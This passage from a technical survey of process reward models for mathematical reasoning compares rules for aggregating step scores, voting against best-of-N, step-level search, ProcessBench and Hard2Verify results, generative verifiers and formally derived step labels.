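Ranking the solutions by the minimum or the product of their step scores selects the wrong one. The correct solution has an early score of 0.3, which lowers both its minimum and its product, although that score meant only that the generator rarely reaches the correct answer from that step. Ranking by the last score selects the correct solution because that score is based on the whole solution.

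Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, made this argument and tested it. They are the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. They reported that the last score worked best for verifiers trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum for verifiers trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. Their detailed results are less clear-cut. The table gives the average accuracy on seven tests, in per cent, when each verifier chose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

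| Verifier | Source of step labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Original Math-Shepherd verifier | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts, filtered by a judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

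The first two verifiers were trained on the same dataset, but the last score was the best rule for one and the worst, by a small margin, for the other. For the first, the last score was best on six of the seven tests but clearly worse than another rule on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of verifier. Majority voting reached 66.2%, and only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat it, using the product or the minimum.

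### Trusting high scores more than low ones

The MiPS study, which trained its verifier on soft labels, found another reason to avoid the minimum and the product. Both depend heavily on low scores, which are ambiguous because soft labels underrate sound steps. A high score is better evidence, because it means that many rollouts did reach the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended rules that reward high scores, such as the maximum, the mean of the odds or the sum of the log-odds:

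$$\max_i p_i,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Raising a step's score from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies its odds by 11, from 9 to 99, but multiplies the product of the scores by only 1.1.

Taking the maximum risks choosing a solution that has one good opening step and then goes wrong, but Wang and colleagues found that this was uncommon, since their verifier usually gave early steps lower scores than later ones. The maximum was therefore mostly a late step's score, which makes it less different from the last score than it looks. When they used only the final few steps, accuracy generally rose as they included a few more, then fell once they included the early ones, whose labels were probably the noisiest. On the Python exercises, summing the log-odds over the last three steps gave 57.8%, compared with 54.2% over all steps and 56.8%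 for a verifier trained on answers.

The best rule also depends on how researchers turn rollouts into labels. With three 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, using the maximum step score beat using the minimum by 2.3 to 3.5 points when the verifier was trained on soft labels, but was 1.1 to 2.2 points worse when it was trained on hard labels. Hard labels tend to overrate steps, so low scores from a verifier trained on them are more informative than high ones. Math-Shepherd's labels are hard and behave more like judgements of correctness than a true forecast would, which may explain why the last score was not reliably best in the Qwen comparison.

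### Best-of-N or a weighted vote

Once each solution *i* has a single score $s_i$, best-of-N needs no further calculation, while weighted voting picks the answer whose solutions have the largest total score:

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)\,s_i.$$

Suppose the generator writes six solutions to the egg problem. Three forget the baking and answer 26, two are right and answer 18, and one forgets breakfast and answers 24:

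| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks 26, best-of-N picks 24 and weighted voting picks 18. The verifier scored one wrong solution too highly, but the combined scores of two moderately good ones outweigh it.

Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Squaring all six scores would keep every solution's rank, but the totals would become 0.12, 0.50 and 0.81, and 24 would win. Weighted voting behaves like majority voting when the scores are nearly equal and like best-of-N when they are widely spread. Multiplying step scores spreads the solution scores more widely than taking the minimum, so the rule for combining step scores also affects the vote.

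Results differ on whether voting improves on best-of-N. In DIVERSE, Li and colleagues used verifiers trained without step labels, and code-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.9% with best-of-N to 82.3% with voting. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that weighted voting lowered final-answer error by about one point for the fine-tuned model and slightly more after reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI saw no noticeable gain. In Math-Shepherd, weighting the votes with the PRM lowered the three large generators' accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points on GSM8K but raised it by 0.7 to 1.3 points on MATH.

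Math-Shepherd's researchers suggested that voting can do harm when the verifier is already good enough for the task. This fits most of the evidence. In the rows below, voting tends to help most where the verifier alone has the smallest lead over majority voting, or none:

| Generator | Test | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Gain over best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (DIVERSE) | GSM8K | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 | +16.4 |
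| text-davinci-002 (DIVERSE) | GSM8K | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 | +6.2 |
| davinci (DIVERSE) | GSM8K | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 | +3.6 |
| Mistral-7B after RL (Math-Shepherd) | MATH500 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 43.5 | +2.4 |
| Mistral-7B after RL (Math-Shepherd) | GSM8K | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.1 | +0.7 |
| Mistral-7B before RL (Math-Shepherd) | MATH500 | 35.1 | 37.3 | 38.3 | +1.0 |
| Mistral-7B before RL (Math-Shepherd) | GSM8K | 83.9 | 87.1 | 86.3 | −0.8 |

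The Mistral rows are especially useful because the verifier stayed the same while reinforcement learning (RL) improved the generator. On GSM8K, voting lowered accuracy before RL and raised it afterward. The researchers thought the verifier was no longer strong enough for the improved generator. The results for Math-Shepherd's ORM, a weaker verifier that judged the same solutions from the three large generators, also fit this explanation. Voting raised the ORM's accuracy on MATH by 1.6 to 1.7 points, more than it raised the PRM's, and changed the ORM's accuracy on GSM8K by less than half a point.

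In best-of-N, one wrong solution scored at 0.99 beats eighty right ones scored at 0.95, whereas the eighty win a weighted vote because their scores are added together. DIVERSE's small verifier scored 100 solutions per problem, so it had many chances to overrate one. Best-of-N can do better than a weighted vote when the verifier is good but the generator keeps repeating one mistake. In a weighted vote, forty wrong solutions at 0.1 each add up to 4.0 and beat three right ones at 0.95, which add up to 2.85, even though the verifier scored every right solution above every wrong one.

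Weighted voting also needs informative votes to improve on the verifier alone. On CLUTRR, the test of family relationships, majority voting with code-davinci-002 got only 43.8%, and weighted voting did no better than the verifier alone. The smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence, because one point on MATH500 is five problems. Chance errors in the best-of-N figures would also produce some of the pattern, since a figure that is low by chance makes the verifier look weak and the gain from voting look large.

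Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, so unlike best-of-N, it does not apply directly to a proof or a piece of code.

### Using scores while the solution is being written

The methods so far start only once every solution is complete. A step-level verifier can also score partial solutions, so a system can drop a bad start before the generator uses more computation on it. The simplest way to do this is to keep only the highest-scoring candidate at each step, as DeepMind's PRM-RL did when it produced training solutions.

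In early experiments, DeepMind also tried this for answering test problems, and final-answer error was 1 to 2 points higher than when the verifier ranked complete solutions. One likely reason is that the system cannot undo a step. If the verifier wrongly scores a bad first step highest, every later step builds on it, whereas 96 complete solutions will include many other first steps. A correct step may also not be useful. A line that only restates the egg problem is correct and might outscore a riskier line that makes progress.

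Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that forecasts of eventual success suit search better than judgements of correctness. Rollout labels are a poor record of mistakes because they forecast success, but this may be an advantage in search. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed eight candidates for each step and their 72-billion-parameter PRM chose one. This averaged 66.6% over seven tests, compared with 62.5% for majority voting over eight complete solutions and 66.5% for an ORM of the same size choosing among eight. With a 7-billion-parameter PRM, the search averaged 63.5%. Searching step by step was therefore not clearly better than using an outcome verifier to choose among finished solutions.

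Keeping several partial solutions at once makes an early misjudgement less costly. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, did this with a *step-level beam search*:

1. The system holds $B_1$ partial solutions.
2. The generator proposes $B_2$ next steps for each of them.
3. A value model, which forecasts success on a scale from −1 to 1, scores all $B_1\times B_2$ extended solutions.
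4. The system keeps the best $B_1$ and repeats until they are finished, then returns the one with the highest score.

With $B_1=2$ and $B_2=3$, a search on the egg problem would begin with six possible first steps and might keep 16 − 3 = 13 and 3 + 4 = 7. If the generator then extended 16 − 3 = 13 with both 13 × 2 = 26 and 13 − 4 = 9, a good value model would drop the multiplication.

In AlphaMath, the value model is a small extra layer on the generator itself, so scoring is cheap. It learned from tree searches on about 15,000 questions with known answers, without any human step labels. The generator, based on DeepSeekMath-7B, could also run Python code. On MATH, with $B_2=5$ throughout, Chen and colleagues measured:

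| Method | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, likeliest tokens | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| Majority vote of 5 | 61.8 | 2.9 |
| Beam search, $B_1=1$ | 62.8 | 3.1 |
| Beam search, $B_1=3$ | 66.3 | 2.3 |
| Beam search, $B_1=5$ | 66.0 | 4.7 |
| Full tree search, 40 simulations | 64.0 | 10.1 |

The fairest comparison is between voting and the search with $B_1=1$, since both sample about five versions of each step, and the search scores only one point higher. The search with $B_1=3$ considers up to 15 candidates per step but was faster because its solutions were shorter. These results are compatible with DeepMind's, which came from a harder test. DeepMind compared its search with using the same kind of verifier on finished solutions, whereas AlphaMath compared its search with plain voting. AlphaMath's gain may therefore come more from having a value model than from using it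 at every step.

The value model also made confident mistakes. Its scores for wrong solutions on the test problems clustered near −1 and near 1. No beam width helps much when the model rates a wrong path as nearly certain to succeed. The search also needed varied proposals and did worse when the generator sampled more conservatively.

### Revising solutions

Step verdicts can guide the revision of finished solutions too. A system of this kind might start with ten solutions, score their steps, copy the best ones and drop the worst. The generator then rewrites each remaining solution in response to the verifier's comments. If the rewrite raises the solution's score, the system accepts it. If the score falls from *s* to *s′*, the system accepts the rewrite with probability

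$$\left(\frac{s'}{s}\right)^{1/T},$$

where a higher *T* makes it more tolerant. With *T* = 0.8, a rewrite that lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4 has a 42% chance of acceptance. Accepting some worse versions lets the system abandon an approach that scores well but leads nowhere, and a limit on copies stops one highly rated solution from taking over. After several rounds, a weighted vote picks the answer.

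Without a verifier, a rewrite can make a correct solution wrong as easily as it can correct a wrong one. Step scores can prevent this, but only if they rank correct solutions above wrong ones. Each round of rewriting also gives the generator another chance to produce a wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly, much as drawing more samples does in best-of-N.

### Agreement between different models

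Choosing an answer may not require a trained verifier at all. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and then asked a panel of four models to solve it independently, once each. The panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. None of them saw the 12 solutions, and the system chose the answer that most of the panel gave. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

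| Method of choosing | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the 12 | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM (an ORM) | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Panel | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

(AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.)

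On MATH500, the panel's lead is statistically significant over both PRMs but not over the ORM. On GPQA, it clearly beats the smaller PRM and the ORM, but its lead over the larger PRM could be noise. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in those columns are weak evidence.

Unlike the verifiers in the test, the panel also had the answers of three other strong models. It scored 70.0% when it answered AIME 2024 directly, higher than the best possible selection from Qwen's 12 solutions. Some of its success therefore comes from solving the problems afresh rather than recognising good solutions. Liu partly addressed this objection by comparing panels of equal size and average accuracy. On AIME 2024, panels of different models beat panels of repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points. Liu attributes this to different models making different mistakes. The correlation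 between errors was 0.68 for samples from one model and 0.47 for models from different families.

Agreement fails when all the models share a misconception. If *p* is the chance that a model solves a given problem and *s* is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer, a panel of *M* models agrees on that answer with probability

$$s^M\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^M\right],$$

where the average is over problems of different difficulty. Liu found unanimous wrong answers on 0.4% of MATH500 problems and 3.0% of GPQA questions. On MMLU-Pro, where ten answer options make it easier for mistakes to coincide, the figure was 14.3%.

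A panel has to generate four complete solutions per problem, whereas a PRM only has to read the candidates. Asking two models first, and the other two only when the first two disagree, reduced this to 2.2 solutions per problem on MATH500, with 95.6% accuracy. Liu also extended the method to code by counting two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on the same inputs. When the whole panel agreed, 95.2% of the programs passed the hidden tests, compared with 52.9% when it split. But the panel compares only results, so it would accept solution E to the egg problem.

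## Whether step scores detect wrong steps

A verifier can be good at choosing right answers without being good at spotting wrong steps. This is partly because "step quality" can mean either whether the step is correct or how likely the solution is to succeed from there.

A solution is usually more likely to reach the right answer after a correct step than after a wrong one, but there are exceptions. Suppose a solution to the egg problem opens by saying that the ducks lay 16 × 7 = 102 eggs a week. The step is wrong, because the product is 112. But the question is about a single day and nothing later depends on the weekly figure, so the solution is about as likely to reach $18 as before. A correct step can also lead to failure. For example, if a valid substitution turns an integral into a harder one, the attempt will probably fail.

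Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, use "PRM" only for a model that judges whether a step is correct, and call a model that predicts success a value model. By that definition, rollout labels train a value model, because a step's label depends on whether the completer can finish the problem from there. The mismatch gets worse as completers improve. The *Athena* paper (2025), which presents a PRM for problems with images, tested a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 as the completer. More than 98% of the steps were labeled correct, because the model usually reached the right answer even from a wrong step. A verifier trained on such labels would have almost no steps marked wrong to learn from.

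### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also from the Qwen team, directly tests whether models can find mistakes. A model reads a problem and a solution divided into steps, then must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a valid deduction from a wrong number is correct.

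One problem asks for the integer *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution states that the cosine repeats every 360° and correctly reduces 568° to 208°. The verifier has to identify the third step as wrong. That step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, so the solution ends up with cos 28° instead of cos 152°.

The test has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first error in each one, and the researchers kept a solution only if three of up to five annotators agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so the remaining mistakes are probably clearer than average.

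The score combines two accuracies. Let $a_{\text{flawed}}$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and $a_{\text{sound}}$ the share of sound solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}}+a_{\text{sound}}}.$$

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions a verifier passes and the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the error, whereas the usual F1 combines precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, and a verifier that approves everything scores 0 because it finds no errors. One verifier in the Qwen experiments passed 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. Its F1 is 7.7%, while the ordinary average would be 49.5%.

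In the annotations, the share of solutions with a right answer that also contained a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues sampled from many models of different strengths, so these are not the trace-error rates of any one system, but the share rose with difficulty for every model. This is a problem for rollout labels, which treat a right answer as proof that the steps leading to it were good enough.

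### The same base model with four sets of labels

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported experiments on where step labels should come from. They trained verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on four sets of labels:

- Math-Shepherd's published data, with rollout labels;
- 860,000 new solutions by Qwen models, with rollout labels from stronger completers;
- the same 860,000 solutions, labelled by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model that the researchers prompted to check each step;
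- PRM800K, with its human labels, minus the problems that also appear in the tests.

They then measured each verifier on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven tests. Majority voting over the same eight solutions got 66.2%.

| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 (%) | F1, GSM8K | F1, MATH | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
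| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The best-of-8 scores span 1.6 points, while the F1 averages span nearly 28. The last three rows rank in opposite order on the two measures. Someone who evaluated verifiers only by best-of-8 would have chosen the verifier trained on Qwen's rollout labels, which is much worse at finding errors than the one trained on human labels.

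The two middle rows give the clearest comparison because only their labels differ. The judge's labels gave an average F1 6.4 points higher, but 13 points lower on GSM8K, so all of their advantage came from harder problems. The human labels in PRM800K come from different problems and from solutions by GPT-4, so that row mixes the effects of the labels and the solutions. Even so, the verifier trained on PRM800K was the best on both olympiad collections, although PRM800K covers only MATH problems and the verifier had less than a third as many training samples.

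The two verifiers trained on rollouts failed in different ways. On OlympiadBench, the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 94% of the sound solutions but found only 7% of the errors, so it accepted most steps whether or not they were correct. The one trained on Qwen's rollouts passed only 41% of the sound solutions and still found only 13% of the errors, so it must have flagged many steps wrongly. One would expect this if the completer often failed on hard problems even after a correct step, because those steps would be labeled 0 and the verifier would learn to reject sound work.

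More rollout data of the same kind did not help much. In an earlier attempt, the team labelled six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems, or at least three million solutions in total. The verifier trained on those averaged 40.2, almost exactly the same as the one trained on 860,000 solutions.

### Why choosing answers hides the difference

Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations for the disagreement between the two measures. One is that generators often reach right answers through flawed reasoning, and best-of-*N* gives full credit for such solutions. Solution E to the egg problem, for example, adds dollars to eggs but still gets the right answer, 18. A strict verifier might reject it and choose a better-reasoned solution that ends in 26, and best-of-*N* would then give the verifier no credit even though it judged the reasoning well.

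This can be only part of the explanation. A strict verifier loses accuracy only when every solution with a right answer among the eight has flawed reasoning, because otherwise it can choose one that is both right and sound. Such batches should be rare on GSM8K and fairly common on olympiad problems.

A related explanation is that many verifiers accept solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, and are credited for the right answer. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in three of them (1.2%), and the one trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%. Every open PRM in the comparison averaged below 50% on such cases across the four collections, except the two that the Qwen team itself released.

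The remaining explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that some verifiers had shifted towards judging the answer, as an ORM does. For four of the PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, and the final step usually states the answer. The lowest score largely decides a solution's rank when the solution's score is the minimum or the product of its step scores.

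That is plausible, but the figure alone doesn't establish it. A verifier that forecasts success should give lower scores as a wrong solution nears its end, because fewer chances to recover remain. Its lowest score would then often fall on the last step, even if its scores reflected the content of every line. The failure to find errors in solutions with right answers is stronger evidence.

The spread is also narrow because the test left little room for improvement. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 74.7% of the problems, and voting already got 66.2% right, so a perfect verifier could have gained only 8.5 points over voting.

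Two larger Qwen verifiers, both with 72 billion parameters, give the clearest sign that choosing answers and finding errors are separate skills. The ORM and the PRM scored almost the same in best-of-8 (68.9% and 69.3%), but on ProcessBench the ORM scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3. The ORM still scored higher on ProcessBench than Math-Shepherd's own verifier (31.5), which fits DeepMind's finding that an ORM learns something about steps without step labels.

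### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

The Qwen team addressed this by combining rollouts with the judge. *Consensus filtering* keeps a solution for training only if both methods put the first error at the same step, or both find no error. Agreement is better evidence than either label alone because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. A completer may repair a mistake, while a judge may overlook it.

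The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A verifier trained on them was clearly better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, but only about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. So in this experiment, adding rollouts to the judge did not improve accuracy. The filter reduced the training data but not the labelling work, because both methods had to process every solution first.

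Filtering also affected which kind of label worked best. On three million unfiltered solutions, hard and soft labels did about equally well. After filtering cut these to 1.5 million, hard labels were substantially better on both measures. Google DeepMind's OmegaPRM researchers had found that soft labels worked better on unfiltered data. Filtering may favor hard labels because the judge removes many of the wrong steps that they mark as correct after a lucky rollout. The extra information in soft labels then mostly reflects how hard it is for the completer to finish the solution, which makes correct steps look doubtful.

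The researchers released two verifiers, made by applying the filter to the larger pool of solutions. These are the two PRMs that did best at finding errors in the study:

| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 61.2 | 65.5 |

The judge's best-of-8 figure comes from choosing the solution with the largest share of steps it labeled correct. The 7-billion-parameter verifier was better at finding errors than the much larger model that helped label its training data. The filter can hardly be the whole reason, because on the smaller pool it only matched the judge's labels. The larger pool of problems probably mattered too.

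### What this means for Math-Shepherd

Math-Shepherd built its PRM to choose right answers and train generators. The Qwen results don't contradict its main finding, that the PRM chose better answers than an ORM trained on the same solutions. The Qwen experiments didn't repeat that comparison, and they used a stronger generator and far fewer solutions per problem.

All four verifiers in the comparison did worse than majority voting, including the one trained on human labels, so this result isn't evidence against rollout labels in particular. The verifier trained on Qwen's rollouts came closest to matching majority voting.

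The results undermine the idea that a rollout label shows whether a step is correct. Math-Shepherd reported that its labels agreed with people's judgments 86% of the time, but measured this only on GSM8K. That is consistent with ProcessBench, where verifiers trained on rollouts did well on GSM8K and badly on harder problems. GSM8K was too easy to reveal this weakness. For difficult mathematics, such verifiers are unreliable for showing a student where a solution went wrong or for checking a proof.

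### Verifiers that reason before they judge

The PRMs discussed so far read a step and output a score directly. A *generative* verifier writes out a check of the step before giving a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these two stages "think" and "judge".

The simplest way to get a step-level verifier is to prompt a general model, and this worked surprisingly well from the start. When Zheng and colleagues introduced ProcessBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 without any training for the task. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Qwen, scored 71.5, and GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning before it answers, scored 61.9. A month later, the best dedicated PRM still scored almost ten points below o1-mini.

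Smaller reasoning models were less dependable judges. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a few words of the instruction could move the F1 score by three or four points. Some models started solving the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the output limit.

The researchers fixed most of this with very little training. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write critiques of solutions from PRM800K, and kept only the critiques that were not too long and whose verdict on every step matched the human label. They then created ThinkPRM by fine-tuning reasoning models on 1,000 of these critiques, which contain about 8,000 step labels. Training the largest model took 4.5 hours on one GPU.

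In one example, ThinkPRM checks a solution to a problem about a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. One step in the solution is that the cut doesn't change the surface area. ThinkPRM counts three faces lost and three gained, and accepts the step.

For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary scoring PRM from the same base model on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench with about 1% of the labels. ThinkPRM was also better at choosing answers to physics questions and programming exercises, although it was trained only on mathematics.

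The 8,000 labels mainly taught ThinkPRM to apply an existing skill in the right format. The base model could already reason about mathematics at length, but the scoring PRM could not use that ability when it scored a step. The result therefore doesn't mean that 8,000 labels contain as much information as 712,000.

Step labels still mattered for choosing the critiques. Khalifa and colleagues kept 65,000 critiques that matched the human labels on every step. When they instead kept critiques whose overall verdict matched the final answer, they got 128,000, but this larger set produced a substantially worse verifier.

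Generative verifiers also have weaknesses. ThinkPRM's scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them poor weights for a vote. After marking one step wrong, it is more likely to mark the next one wrong. It also writes thousands of tokens to check each solution. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, note that checking a solution this way often takes several times as much compute as writing it.

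Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, tried to tell when a judge's verdict deserves trust. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write ten critiques of each step and measured how far the verdicts disagreed. If *p* is the probability of "wrong", averaged over the critiques, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

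which is 0 when all the critiques agree with full confidence and highest when *p* is one half.

On 1,152 steps from PRM800K, this measure separated the judge's good verdicts from its bad ones with a useful but modest score of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge was right on about 79% of the steps. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for this task, though, because only 11% of the steps contained an error, so approving every step would have been right 89% of the time.

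*ScalePRM* (2025) keeps ThinkPRM's format, in which the verifier writes a reason and then a verdict for each step, but trains its verifiers without human or other ground-truth labels.

### Step labels from formal tools

A program can check a step with certainty if the step is written in formal logic. Kamoi and colleagues used this to make training data in a method they call FoVer. Suppose the premises are that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. A model has to prove C and writes two steps:

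1. From "A implies B" and A, conclude B.
2. From B and "A implies B", conclude C.

For each step, a solver called Z3 searches for a situation in which the cited premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds none for step 1, so that step gets a 1. For step 2, it finds that A and B can be true while C is false, so that step gets a 0. C does follow from the full set of premises, but the model cited the wrong premise. A rollout from this point might easily reach the right conclusion, and scoring the step by that result would miss the mistake.

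Kamoi and colleagues used Z3 to label 20,000 steps from logic problems, and Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to label another 20,000 from proofs about grade-school word problems. Half of the steps contain errors. They then trained PRMs on these steps and tested them on solutions in ordinary language.

The training also improved error detection on ProcessBench, where they measured how well the scores separated correct steps from wrong ones, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.67 to 0.77, and a Qwen model with 7 billion from 0.76 to 0.86. These are not F1 scores, so they can't be compared with the Qwen team's results. Despite the large improvements in finding errors, choosing among seven solutions again improved only slightly, by an average of 1.7 points for the Llama model and 1.4 for the Qwen model on four mathematics tests.

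Formal labels can also make a verifier too strict about minor details. In one solution, the generator rounded 245/45 = 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for an integer below it. The rounding is harmless there, but the trained verifier lowered its score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68.

It is unclear why the skill transfers from symbols to prose. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) bounds the error mathematically, but the bound grows with the statistical distance between training and test steps. That distance is close to its maximum when one set is formal notation and the other is English.

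### Olympiad proofs

By 2025, ProcessBench was no longer hard for the best models, and most of its problems have a short final answer that a verifier may already have. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions.

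Under a strict standard, a step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake, or lacked sufficient justification. 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

The table gives F1 scores, computed as on ProcessBench. For "every step", the two accuracies are those on correct steps and on wrong steps.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, every step |
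|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 39.3 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 85.8 |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, the best dedicated verifier on ProcessBench in the team's own comparison, lost more than half its score. General models with no special training for the task, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, did much better. The weaker general models, like the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data, failed by approving nearly every step.

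In a typical miss, Gemini claimed that two polynomials are identical but had shown only that they agree at one point. A 36-billion-parameter verifier from ByteDance accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Such a step looks like a proof and its conclusion may be true, so a verifier has to check what the argument establishes.

Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score on the every-step task from 61.5 to 74.6. Pandit and colleagues also had the smaller gpt-oss-20B vote over up to 16 quick judgements, which gained almost nothing. Khalifa and colleagues had found voting and longer checking about equally useful on easier problems. Perhaps voting helped so little here because quick judgements miss the same subtle gaps every time.

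Asking the models to judge every step, then taking the first step they rejected, raised GPT-5's score for finding the first error from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8. Several weaker models did worse with this method.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers check their own work. Each solver usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a verifier that approved every step would already match the solver's share of correct steps. The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini on wrong steps are a better reason for optimism.

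None of these models is newer than 2025, and general models have become much stronger at mathematics since. In Hard2Verify, the models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better at finding errors, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably beat GPT-5's scores on the same 200 solutions. It is harder to predict how well they would check solutions written by other models of late 2026. All three models that wrote the Hard2Verify solutions caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, most easily, which suggests that better solvers make errors that are harder to find.

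## Using step scores to train the model

Step scores can also serve as rewards while a model learns. In reinforcement learning, the generator, now called the policy, writes solutions to training problems, and an algorithm makes well-rewarded choices more likely. DeepMind's expert iteration did this by fine-tuning the policy on whole solutions that a rule had picked. Most later methods use a *policy gradient*, which changes the policy's parameters in the direction

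$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h\,\nabla\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\right].$$

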